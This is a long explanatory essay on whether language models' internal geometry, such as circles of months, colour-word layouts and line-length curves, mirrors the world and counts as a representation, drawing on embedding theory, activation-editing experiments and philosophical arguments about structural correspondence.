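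Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with word embeddings and with the activation vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The match is close for months and years. The 48 contiguous US states don't form a regular grid, so the researchers had to calculate the eigenvectors numerically. As predicted, the leading patterns in both kinds of vector vary slowly across the country. The comparison with Gemma is mostly visual. Gemma's tokenizer also affects its vectors. It splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar vectors. For the states, the researchers left out Gemma's strongest pattern because it separated two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the others.

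The theory also explains why linear probes can read off coordinates. If a position x runs from −1 to 1, a weighted sum of waves can approximate it:

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

The first wave accounts for 61% of the variation in x, the first three for 83% and the first ten for 94%. A probe limited to the strongest few dimensions therefore does fairly well.

A probe can therefore recover latitude from vectors in which no single direction represents latitude, by adding waves together to form a straight line. This may partly explain why Barenholtz's probes failed on continents left out of their training, since a sum of waves that is straight over some regions may curve outside them.

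### Deleting the links between months

If the circle came only from how often pairs of months appear together, removing those co-occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur. In practice, they set each entry for a pair of months in the co-occurrence matrix to 0, the value for words that appear together only as often as chance predicts. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions.

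The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The researchers left out "May" because it has another meaning.) The dot products of the months' vectors even came close to the similarities the researchers had deleted.

The months stay in order even when they have no direct links to each other, because many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite.

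We can extend the seasons example to show how this works. We give each season ten helper words, such as "ski" and "snow" for winter, with the same similarities as before: 1 for words from the same season, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. We then set all the similarities among the four season names to 0, including each name's similarity with itself, and compute vectors with only four dimensions for all 44 words. The dot products among the season names are 0.85, 0.34 and 0.08, compared with the deleted values of 1, 0.4 and 0.1. The circle has the same shape as before and is about 8% smaller.

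This happens because four dimensions are too few to record the zeros separately. The strongest patterns come from all 44 words together, and changing 16 of the 1,936 entries barely affects them. In the Wikipedia matrix, the months account for only 144 of the 625 million entries. With enough dimensions, an embedding could reproduce the zeros too, so the result depends on compression.

Karkada and colleagues tested this explanation with much smaller matrices. The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not.

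They ran the deletion test only on months, though they expect a similar argument to hold for geography. Barenholtz found that even words that don't state a location can correlate with it. Names of places farther east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", names farther west are closer to American universities such as Purdue, and names farther south are closer to "dengue". But *Reconstructing Maps from Text* found that traditional embedding methods could rebuild maps only if city names appeared together, whereas a method that stores individual contexts didn't need this. Indirect links may therefore be weaker for cities than for months, or the result may depend on the texts and the method.

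### Does the layout mirror the text or the world?

These results could mean that the layout reflects habits of writing, and that its resemblance to the calendar or the globe is a by-product. They could also mean that writers put the structure of the world into their texts, and a model recovers that structure by compressing the texts.

Cases where the text doesn't match the world favour the first reading. Years are evenly spaced in time, but the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about them. The night sky is an even clearer case, because the names of stars and constellations get a sky-like layout only if people write about neighbouring objects together. In the same Wikipedia sample that gave Storan and colleagues their circle of months, how often these names appeared together was almost unrelated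 to how close the objects are in the sky (a correlation of 0.01). Many of the names have other uses. The researchers then searched 24 astronomy books and found four observing guides in which the two were related, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.45. Embeddings made from these four books placed 39 objects roughly on a sphere.

The second reading explains the deletion test better. "Ski" appears near "December" because snow falls in winter in the places most English texts are about. In the mathematical model Karkada and colleagues use to explain the test, the time of year is the common cause of all these word counts, and the strongest patterns in the counts recover it. A model that learned only separate habits about pairs of words could not restore the pairs the researchers deleted.

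A text-trained model recovers the world as people describe it. New Zealanders ski in August, so a circle of months learned from their writing would presumably place "ski" near different months than one learned from Northern Hemisphere writing. The method also works for invented places: *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports that word statistics from *The Lord of the Rings* encode the spatial layout of Middle-earth, which exists only in stories and their accompanying maps.

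The two readings are therefore mostly compatible. Text statistics explain how the layout arises, and the world explains much of why the text has those statistics. Where the text and the world differ, the layout seems to follow the text.

This partly supports Marcus's objection. If any compressed record of word counts should show circles and smooth curves, finding them in a language model is little evidence that the model uses a map. But his contrast between correlations and maps is too sharp. In the compressed record, similarities between vectors reflect distances between months, even for pairs that never appear together, which isn't true of a plain list of associations. Whether such a layout represents anything depends on what the model does with it, which is also what Davis's bet was about.

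### Words in context

The theory gives each word one vector, whereas a language model computes a new vector for a word in each text. When Karkada and colleagues gave a language model only the names of the months, "May" stayed off the circle at every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", it moved closer to the circle from layer to layer. Attention can use the earlier words to identify "May" as the month, but the theory doesn't describe how the vector then moves to its place on the circle.

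The layout of star names depends on context even more. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found their sphere with prompts about closeness, such as "the closest constellation to X is". With general prompts, such as "the temperature of X is", it almost vanished from the eight strongest dimensions and was weak even in the top 32. The training text is the same in both cases, so explaining the difference also requires an account of what the prompt does. Storan and colleagues note that their theorems cover word embeddings, and that applying them to a language model's activations depends on an empirical assumption.

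It is also unclear what the sphere is for. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked for the coordinates directly, the models that reason before answering located most stars, galaxies and other celestial objects to within 1°, far more accurately than probes could recover them from the sphere. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was one of these models, although its sphere was by far the hardest to decode. Precise positions must therefore be stored somewhere else, or in another form. Models don't always use the circle of months either. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February.

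Unlike simple word embeddings, transformers could give every item an arbitrary vector and keep the links between items in a separate lookup table, stored in their weights. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained transformers to memorise which points in an artificial network are connected. The points' vectors came to reflect how many steps apart the points were, even for pairs that had never appeared together in training. A lookup table would have fitted the training data equally well, and they argue that the usual explanations, such as limited space or a preference for simpler solutions, don't account for the geometry. In a much simpler model, they trace the geometry to a tendency to learn the strongest patterns first, but why it arises in transformers is still an open question.

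## Do colour words in language models have the structure of colour perception?

Colour is a hard test for a model that has learned only from text, because writers rarely mention facts such as that orange looks more like red than like blue, which anyone who can see colours already knows. They mention far more often that Lyon is in France or that April follows March. Colour is also a convenient test, because psychologists have measured how similar colours look to people, and researchers can compare those measurements with the similarities between colour words in the model.

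*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) cites recent studies in which people born blind knew a good deal about which colours are alike. These studies count against an old philosophical view, going back at least to John Locke and David Hume, that people born blind cannot acquire coherent knowledge of colour. The participants presumably learned much of this from what other people said, so a language model might be able to learn it too.

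### Comparing two patterns of similarity

The usual yardstick is CIELAB, a space with three coordinates. L stands for lightness, a runs from green to red, and b runs from blue to yellow. The distance between two colours,

√((L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²),

approximates how different they look, and people can just notice a distance of about 2.3. On a typical screen, pure red is at (53, 80, 67), orange at (75, 24, 79) and pure blue at (32, 79, −108).

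We can't compare these coordinates directly with a model's vectors, which have thousands of numbers, and there is no reason the vector for "red" should resemble red. In 1970, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman suggested looking instead for a second-order isomorphism, a match between the relations among things and the relations among their representations. As *Representational geometry* points out, this also avoids having to match individual units in one system to units in the other.

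Suppose two imaginary models have these cosine similarities between their vectors for three colour words:

| Pair | Distance in CIELAB | Similarity in model A | Similarity in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 61 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Red and blue | 176 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Orange and blue | 200 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Model A puts the pairs in the same order as CIELAB. Model B has "red" closest to "blue", perhaps because sports reporters often mention red and blue teams together. One common score, Kendall's τ, compares the rows two at a time. It is the number of agreements about their order minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons. Model A scores (3 − 0)/3 = 1 and model B scores (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Three colours are far too few for a real test, since a model with random similarities would have a one-in-six chance of scoring 1.

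### BERT and its relatives

Abdou and colleagues tested three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Using a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour chips, they placed each colour word at the average CIELAB position of the chips given that name. The 18 most common words form 153 pairs.

When the colour words appeared in sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA reached a τ of 0.23 to 0.26. RoBERTa reached 0.33 when given the words on their own. A τ of 0.25 means that the model and CIELAB match on about 62% of the comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so it is probably real, but it is modest and hardly better than the 0.23 from fastText, a set of fixed word embeddings.

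The results of their second method look much more impressive. They represented each chip as a mixture of word vectors, weighted by how many people had used each word for it, and fitted a linear probe to predict the chip's CIELAB coordinates from that mixture. After they subtracted the probe's score on shuffled colours, BERT and ELECTRA scored 0.74 to 0.78 at their best layers.

But the mixtures already contain information about colour. If half the people call a chip green and half call it blue, its vector lies halfway between those of the two words. A probe can then learn to place the chip between green and blue chips, even if the word vectors are arbitrary. Shuffling the colours doesn't control for this, because it also breaks the link between the mixtures and the colours. This may be why simple word counts did nearly as well, scoring 0.70 to 0.72.

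The probe did worst on chips that people mostly called green or blue, and warm colours generally aligned better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues link this to an earlier finding that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects they talk about tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds cool. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", also aligned less well. Both results make sense if the geometry comes from co-occurrence statistics.

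### Ten languages and six newer models

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) is a much larger study. It covers five text-only models and PaliGemma2-3B, which was also trained on images. One dataset has 8,521 plain descriptions of colours in ten languages, including English, Polish, Korean and Chinese. Another has 21,364 colour names, many of them figurative, such as "garden's darkest night", in six languages.

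For each layer, Loyola and colleagues averaged a description's activation vectors over its tokens. They then compared the similarities among descriptions with the similarities among the colours in CIELAB. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, turns every distance d into a similarity,

exp(−d²/2σ²),

where σ is the median distance, and then compares the two whole tables of similarities. Identical patterns score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. They used the same measure to compare languages, by taking the same colours described in two languages and checking whether the model arranged them in the same way.

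| Model | Match with CIELAB, best layer | Match with CIELAB, last layer | Match between languages, layer 0 | Match between languages, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 (layer 1) | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 (layer 1) | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 (layer 0) | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.22 (layer 0) | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 (layer 0) | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

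For plain English descriptions, the match with CIELAB is weak even at its best and nearly vanishes by the last layer. The match between languages is much stronger but also declines, though not always steadily. In Gemma-2-9B, it falls to 0.13 halfway through the layers and then partly recovers. In PaliGemma2, it falls from 0.56 to 0.34, so training on images didn't prevent the decline.

Loyola and colleagues conclude that the geometry the models learn reflects how languages name colours, which is partly the same across languages, rather than how colours look. They think early layers pick up some perceptual structure from phrases like "sky blue", and later layers discard it because it doesn't help much in predicting the next word.

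Their detailed results support the naming part of this conclusion, perhaps more strongly than they claim. Layer 0 holds the starting vectors, before attention has combined information from different words. At that point, "dark green" and "bright green" have similar averages because they share the word "green", and they are also fairly close in CIELAB. Shared words could therefore explain most of the match, even if the vectors for "green" and "blue" were unrelated. Consistent with this, descriptions containing a basic colour word scored 0.31 to 0.41, while the others, such as "dull teal", scored only 0.07 to 0.10. Shared fragments of words may also explain some of the match between languages in the first layers, as Loyola and colleagues acknowledge.

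A model can have a low alignment score and still contain information about colour. A linear probe on Mistral's sixth layer distinguished warm from cool colours with 96.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A probe can pick out the few directions that matter for colour, whereas the alignment score depends on every difference between two descriptions, including their length and grammar. Loyola and colleagues argue that layers with better alignment also do better on colour tasks, but only 15 of the 120 correlations they calculated were statistically significant.

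### Why other studies find a better match

Modell and colleagues did find a colour wheel, in an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors. The words run from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. However, the researchers had removed pale and greyish colours and names that didn't obviously refer to a colour, and they looked only at the few strongest dimensions. They considered it only weakly plausible that distances along the loop match distances in hue. Their prompt also asked for the colour of an object, whereas Loyola and colleagues used bare descriptions. This difference may matter, because prompts had a large effect on the layout of star names.

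Studies of what models write give even higher scores. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of colours. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.89 with people's and formed a colour wheel when plotted. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) used 93 colours and a stricter test. They removed the colour labels from both the people's and the model's ratings, had an algorithm pair up the colours using only the pattern of similarities, and counted how many colours it paired with themselves. In the three-colour example, model A would get all three right, but model B would get only red right because its "blue" takes the place of orange in the pattern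 of similarities.

| Compared with ratings by people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours paired correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| Chance | 0 | 1.1% |

CIELAB itself fails this test almost completely. It is a good guide to small differences between colours but a poorer one to how people rate very different colours, so a model could match human judgments well and still match CIELAB badly. (*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes a deeper objection from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who argued that people's similarity judgments break the rules that any distance must obey.)

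The GPT results don't contradict those of Loyola and colleagues, because the studies tested different things. The GPT prompts identified colours by codes such as #FF0000, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. A model can calculate with these numbers without using the vectors for colour words. It can't have used the simple distance between the codes, since that paired only 5.4% of the colours correctly, but it may have combined the numbers with other knowledge. GPT-4 is also much larger than the models in the multilingual study and had images in its training data. Marjieh and colleagues doubt that the images helped much, because GPT-4 improved on its predecessors about as much for musical pitch as for colour.

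The language of the prompt also affects how a model names colours. Russian has separate basic words for dark and light blue. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 in Russian to name colour chips from their codes, it used the dark-blue word most often for 18 chips and the light-blue word for 33. For Russian speakers, the figures were 29 and 26. The model had learned the distinction but placed the boundary somewhat differently.

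### Models that have seen colours

Colour structure fades in the later layers of some models trained on images, so a lack of visual input may not be the only reason it fades in text-only models. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) tested eleven image models against a set of overlapping human colour categories based on a large survey. In the models trained to match images with text, agreement with these categories started high and fell steadily through the layers. Agreement persisted in two models trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, a task for which exact colours matter. What a model has to predict therefore seems at least as important as whether it has seen colours.

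Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, went further and edited the colours. They showed three models images of coloured shapes and averaged the activations for each colour to get a vector for it. The vectors for 100 hues form a closed loop, but a distorted one, with the hues that English speakers call green bunched together. Then they gave the models photographs and replaced the part of each activation vector h that lay along the original colour's vector v_A with an equal amount of the new colour's vector v_B:

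h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B.

The models output the new colour in 85% to 96% of cases. Directions from trained probes worked in only 4% of cases for two of the three models, another example of a probe finding something that the model doesn't use.

Savietto and colleagues also asked the models which of several coloured squares looked most like a target. The models' confidence correlated with how clearly one square stood out as the best match, at 0.78 to 0.84 when similarity was measured between colour vectors and 0.60 to 0.66 when it was measured by distance around the colour wheel. This suggests that later computation depends on how close the colour vectors are, but the evidence is only correlational and concerns colours in pictures rather than colour words.

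### A colour key without a map

Colour spaces are analog in one sense, because positions in them can vary smoothly with hue and lightness. A position in CIELAB consists of three continuous values. Together they specify a shade of turquoise, but not that a particular car is turquoise or where the car is.

A colour wheel with words written around it is more like the colour key beside a map than the map itself, because it would be the same whatever the model was reading about. A key shows that one shade of green is lighter than another, but not which regions are green. One could still argue that the wheel is a map with colours in place of cities, since Camp allows maps of domains that are spatial only in a broad sense, and moving "turquoise" towards "blue" would change its distance from all the other words. The wheel isn't a set of sentences, because "turquoise" isn't a claim until something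 connects it with the car.

It is also unclear whether text-only models use the smooth variation, because Abdou, Modell, Loyola and their colleagues all measured vectors without editing them. Researchers could test this with the same averaging method as for the seating plan. They would give a model the sentence "the paint is red", replace the vector for "red" with the average of the vectors for "red" and "yellow", and check whether the model treats the paint as orange or splits its predictions between red and yellow.

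## When does a resemblance to the world count as a representation of it?

Structural correspondences, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world, are so common that finding one shows very little about whether a model represents those things. In the activations of many language models, for example, the months lie on a circle, and in some models the colour words form a rough colour wheel. These patterns alone are weak evidence that the models represent the calendar or the colours. Yet *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes that Llama-2 has learned coherent representations of space and time, because the maps that Gurnee and Tegmark decoded match the real world so well.

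The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in a 1928 reply to Bertrand Russell that it is easy to make objects mirror a structure if we can invent the relations between them. Suppose three coins are named Paris, Lyon and Cairo, and one coin "outranks" another if its city is farther north. The coins then mirror the north–south order of the cities perfectly, as would any other three objects given the same names. Counting only real relations, such as the distance between two activation vectors, rules out invented ones like "outranking". But a network with thousands of dimensions and dozens of layers contains a great many real relations, and some of them will match something in the world by chance.

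### The octopus

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its replies may sound sensible, but it has never come across a coconut, and nothing seems to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

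Anders Søgaard answered in 2023 that structure could provide the missing connection. If the relations among the octopus's internal states match the relations among coconuts, palm trees and beaches, perhaps the states are about those things. As it stands, this reply faces Newman's objection, because the relations among the states will also match the relations among many things that have nothing to do with islands.

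### What it takes to exploit a correspondence

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, works out what more the reply would need. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A structural correspondence alone doesn't make something a representation, because such correspondences are everywhere.
2. It can do so if the system exploits it, which means that the correspondence helps to explain why the system succeeds at some task.
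3. Exploitation requires causal sensitivity (later processing responds to the internal relations) and relevance to success (the system does better when those relations match the outside ones).
4. What counts as success depends on what shaped the system's behaviour in the past. For a language model, that is its training.
5. Next-token training favours probable text, whereas training on human feedback can favour true answers.

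He concludes that text-only models could represent the world, and that only experiments can show whether they do.

The standard example of exploitation is the place cells of rats. The links between these cells mirror the layout of the places the cells stand for. According to several models of route planning, a rat's brain can activate the cells regardless of where the rat is, and use the links to find a short route to a goal. If the links matched the layout badly, the rat would choose worse routes.

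Causal sensitivity rules out relations that don't affect what the system does. In an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, slight differences in hue between a person's neurons might happen to mirror something in that person's surroundings, but no process in the brain responds to those differences. Relevance to success rules out accidental matches. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the brain computed with the distances between its patterns, the asteroids wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

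For language models, the more serious worry is that the match with the world is indirect. A model's geometry might mirror how people use words, which in turn mirrors the world. The model could then succeed because its geometry matches word use, and its match with the world would be a side effect.

### If Poland moved its capital

A frog snaps at small black things that fly past. Frogs kept this habit because such things were usually food, so a frog that catches a speck of dirt has failed, even though it did what frogs normally do. Williams applies the same reasoning to training language models. Next-token training adjusts a model towards whatever people wrote, true or false. In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second network learns to predict their preferences. The model then learns to score well with that network, so an answer can score badly because it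 is false.

Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard yet. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

The contrast seems a little too clean. Raters who hadn't heard the news would also prefer "Warsaw", so human feedback tracks what raters believe. And a model trained only on next tokens may still need the facts. As Williams says, it could first work out the real capital and then adjust the answer to suit a writer who is bad at geography. (He also describes Gurnee and Tegmark as having trained their models on texts about places and dates. In fact they probed existing models, which matters on an account that makes so much of training history.)

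In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant thinks similarity gives only potential representation, and that what a model represents depends more on norms of use. A map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon when someone uses it to get around Brussels. On this view, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts its makers had in mind, rather than directly representing the world. This doesn't really conflict with Williams's account, because Ruyant asks what the whole model represents to its users, which leaves open what its internal states represent for the model's own processing.

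### Moving cities around

The experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to what Williams asks for in the case of places. They gave GPT-Neo, a small model with 1.3 billion weights, prompts of the form "[city] is located in the country of". At the twelfth layer, they edited the activation vector h for the city's name, using a probe that estimates the city's coordinates from h. If L is the probe's error, steps of the form

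h ← h − ∂L/∂h

bring the estimate closer to the city's true position, and steps with the opposite sign move it farther away.

Editing the vector eighty steps away from the true position cut the share of correct countries by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero. Eighty steps towards it raised the share by only 0.18 points. The researchers suggest that GPT-Neo was already doing about as well as it could. But the probe's error can't fall below zero, so edits towards the true position soon make little difference to the vector. Edits away from it may carry the vector far from any that normally occurs, which could make the answer wrong whatever the vector represented.

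They also moved the vector for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the answer. These scores came from a classifier that the researchers trained on the model's last layer, so they don't show what the model itself would have written.

Williams has two further objections. The researchers scored GPT-Neo's answers by whether they were true, but by his standard they should have scored them by how probable they were as text, because GPT-Neo had no training on human feedback. The researchers also varied only the match with real geography. To show that the model exploits this match, they would have to compare it with alternatives, such as the match with word statistics.

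### One vector for many capitals

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) provide better evidence that a model computes with a particular relation between vectors. They gave GPT2-Medium the capital of France as an example and asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they checked which word the model would produce if it stopped there. After layer 18, the word was "Poland". Layer 19 then added a vector o to the residual stream, and the word became "Warsaw".

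They saved o and tried it on text that has nothing to do with capitals, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times. When "China" was due to come next, they used o to replace what would have been added by the feed-forward parts of layers 18 to 23, which process each token separately. The model then predicted "Beijing". Across all the countries, the edit raised the correct capital from roughly tenth to roughly third among the model's predictions. The capital ranked first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37%, the edit had no real effect, perhaps because the model had never learned the capitals of less familiar countries. The mechanism seems to work only for one-to-one relations.

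Williams takes this as a hint that language models are causally sensitive to offsets between vectors, though he admits he is extending the result speculatively. The result doesn't particularly favour maps. The direction of the vector o stands for "capital of" and is unrelated to where the countries are. Merullo and colleagues compare the step to applying a function to an argument, which is at least as close to how sentences combine their parts as to how maps do.

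Directions in a model's activations can stand for spatial relations too. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in 74.3% of cases, pushing activations along directions for relations such as "above" changed the relation between two objects in the model's output. But a direction for "above" might match either the arrangement of objects or the way people use the word.

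### Circles of days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use the circles in which they arrange days and months, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 questions about months and 29 of 49 about days right, while Mistral 7B got 125 and 31. GPT-2 also has both circles, but it got only 10 questions about months and 8 about days right, about what guessing would give. Its circles resemble the year and the week but don't help it with this task.

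For Mistral and Llama, the researchers edited the vector for the starting day. They fitted a probe that puts day number a at

(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)),

moved the vector to another day's position on this circle, and replaced everything else in the vector with its average over all the prompts. The vector then held no information about the starting day except its position on the circle. In early layers, this edit changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector did.

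They also moved Mistral's vector to points inside and outside the circle, where no day lies, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle. The point halfway between Monday and Wednesday has the same angle as Tuesday, so Mistral should answer as if the day were Tuesday. We would expect the same kind of result in the averaging test for the seating plan if later layers use the layout.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, got a different result when they edited the vector for the answer at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved it in a straight line from one day to another, the probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent. When they followed a curve fitted through the average vectors for all the days, the answers went through the days in order. This is to be expected,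 because a curve from Tuesday to Thursday that passes through the average vector for Wednesday should produce "Wednesday" on the way. More tellingly, when they searched for edits that would make the output change in a natural way, those edits traced the same curve. Distances along the curve also matched differences between the model's output probabilities better than straight-line distances did (correlations of 0.89 and 0.53 for months). *The Shape of Beliefs* similarly found that straight-line edits push predictions further off target than edits along the curve do.

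The two results for days may both be right. Layer 28 is close to the output, where the model has to choose between separate words, and Engels and colleagues edited much earlier layers.

It is still unclear how much models use the circle to do the arithmetic. To find the day two days after Monday, a model could rotate Monday's position by two-sevenths of a circle, which would use the layout. Or it could use the angle only to identify Monday, then look up the day two days later. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B counts months by adding ordinary numbers, so a model may use a circle to identify the starting point and some other part to do the addition.

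### Counting to the end of a line

The clearest example of a model computing with distances comes from a more mundane task, breaking lines in text of a fixed width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic first published in October 2025, examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, a line can hold 50 characters and already has 42, ending in "also called". The word "tin" would fit but "aluminum" would not, so the model should start a new line if "aluminum" comes next. The model receives tokens without character counts, so it has to work out the count itself.

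The model starts from the length of each token, which the token's starting vector encodes. In the first two layers, several attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) turn these lengths into a running character count. Each head attends to the last line break and estimates the count from the number of tokens since then, at about four characters per token, with a correction for long or short ones. Adding these crude estimates together gives a fairly accurate count.

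The average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a curve that twists mostly through six dimensions. A linear probe still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. At the line breaks, the model encodes the width of the previous lines on a second curve.

Next, the model has to compare the count with the width. Suppose, to simplify, that both curves are circles, with a count of i at an angle of 2i degrees and a width of k at 2k degrees. An attention score depends on the dot product of two vectors, which here is the cosine of the angle between them. If a head first turns the count forward by 16 degrees, the score is

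cos(2(k − i − 8)°),

which is highest when exactly eight characters remain. A count of 42 and a width of 50 give a score of 1, and so do 72 and 80, while 20 and 50 give only 0.72. One head can therefore handle lines of any width. If the counts lay on a straight line instead, the dot product would be proportional to ik, which keeps growing and has no peak near the end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate one curve onto the other in this way. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a head's weights act on them, the best-matching pairs have a similarity of nearly 1. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets.

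Late in the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary ranks a place that needs a line break above one that doesn't about 91% of the time.

When the researchers replaced the average vector for a count of 42 with the one for another count, changing only the six dimensions, the prediction of a line break changed too. They also produced a kind of optical illusion by inserting "@@" into the example, which disrupted the line break without making the line longer. Programs that compare two versions of a file use this string as a marker, and some of the heads that measure lines attend to it.

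This example meets Williams's conditions about as well as any so far. Later layers respond to the relation between two positions, and the model makes mistakes when that relation is wrong. But it is also an easy case, because the characters are part of the text rather than something in the world that the text describes, and predicting the next token depends on them directly.

### Separating the world from the words

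There is such a gap for countries and capitals, and Williams proposes a test to address it. The test needs countries whose capital is not the city most often mentioned with them. People probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Experimenters could edit a layer so that its geometry fits the real capitals more closely, and in a separate run edit it to fit the most common word pairs. Both edits should move the vectors equally far, because a larger edit might do more damage just because of its size. If the model relies on the real relation, there should be a layer where fitting the capitals improves its answers more than fitting the word pairs does. Better answers are more probable ones if the model was trained only on next tokens, and more accurate ones if it was trained on human feedback.

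Nobody seems to have run this test, though some studies have done parts of it. Karkada and colleagues changed only the word statistics, by deleting the links between months, but they looked at the resulting layout and not at any model's answers. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function of ordinary word embeddings could predict. This took out a third or less of the variation, but a probe's R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions made almost no difference. However, these scores measure what a probe can recover, so they don't show which part of the activations the model uses.

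A small artificial example shows that a network trained to predict the next token can do so by first representing the state of the world. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained transformers on random walks across a grid. Each walk had to finish at a set point, and some versions added obstacles or a second possible endpoint. These conditions change the probabilities for the next step, but the grid stays the same. After the attention layer, the activations encoded the walker's position and the time in nearly the same way in every version, and later processing turned this into the probabilities for that version. Recurrent networks, an older design, predicted the steps equally well without a separate stage for position, so good predictions alone don't show that a network has such a stage.

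### When a layout works as a map

A layout of vectors is map-like for the model only if the model computes with its distances or directions. If later layers use a city's vector only as a label for looking up facts about the city, the model does not use the layout.

The line-breaking curves meet this condition because the model uses the gap between the current position and the end of the line, which are like two marks on a ruler. The curves are therefore maps in the relevant sense, though very small ones. The circle of days meets the condition only if the model adds days by moving around it.

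We can also ask whether a network uses the same layout for many purposes. When the traveller adds Dijon to her map, she can read off its distance from Lyon as well as its direction from Paris. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested something similar with small transformers and 5,075 real cities, which appeared in the training data only as code numbers. The seven training tasks involved working out distances, angles, compass directions and the like. Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities in threads for distances, on a sheet for angles and in scattered clusters for compass directions. Yet a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from most of these networks. A network trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities in a layout recognisably like a world map.

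Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained this last network on one kind of question about them at a time. Learning the new cities from angles also made it much better at the other tasks involving them, but after learning them from distances, it could use them only for distances. On a real map, a few distances would be enough to locate a new city, and its location would give its direction from every other city. The cause may be how further training changes a network, since it could use the old cities for all seven tasks. But a network can evidently have a good map in its activations and still learn about a new city without adding it to that map.

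## How do language models keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity?

A model can learn during training that Lyon is in France, but when it reads "Ann lives in Rome, Bo lives in Oslo", it has to get the facts from the text. If its activations recorded only which names had appeared, they would be the same after "Ann lives in Oslo, Bo lives in Rome", and the model couldn't work out where Bo lives. It also has to record which attribute (Rome or Oslo) belongs to which entity (Ann or Bo), and this is called the binding problem.

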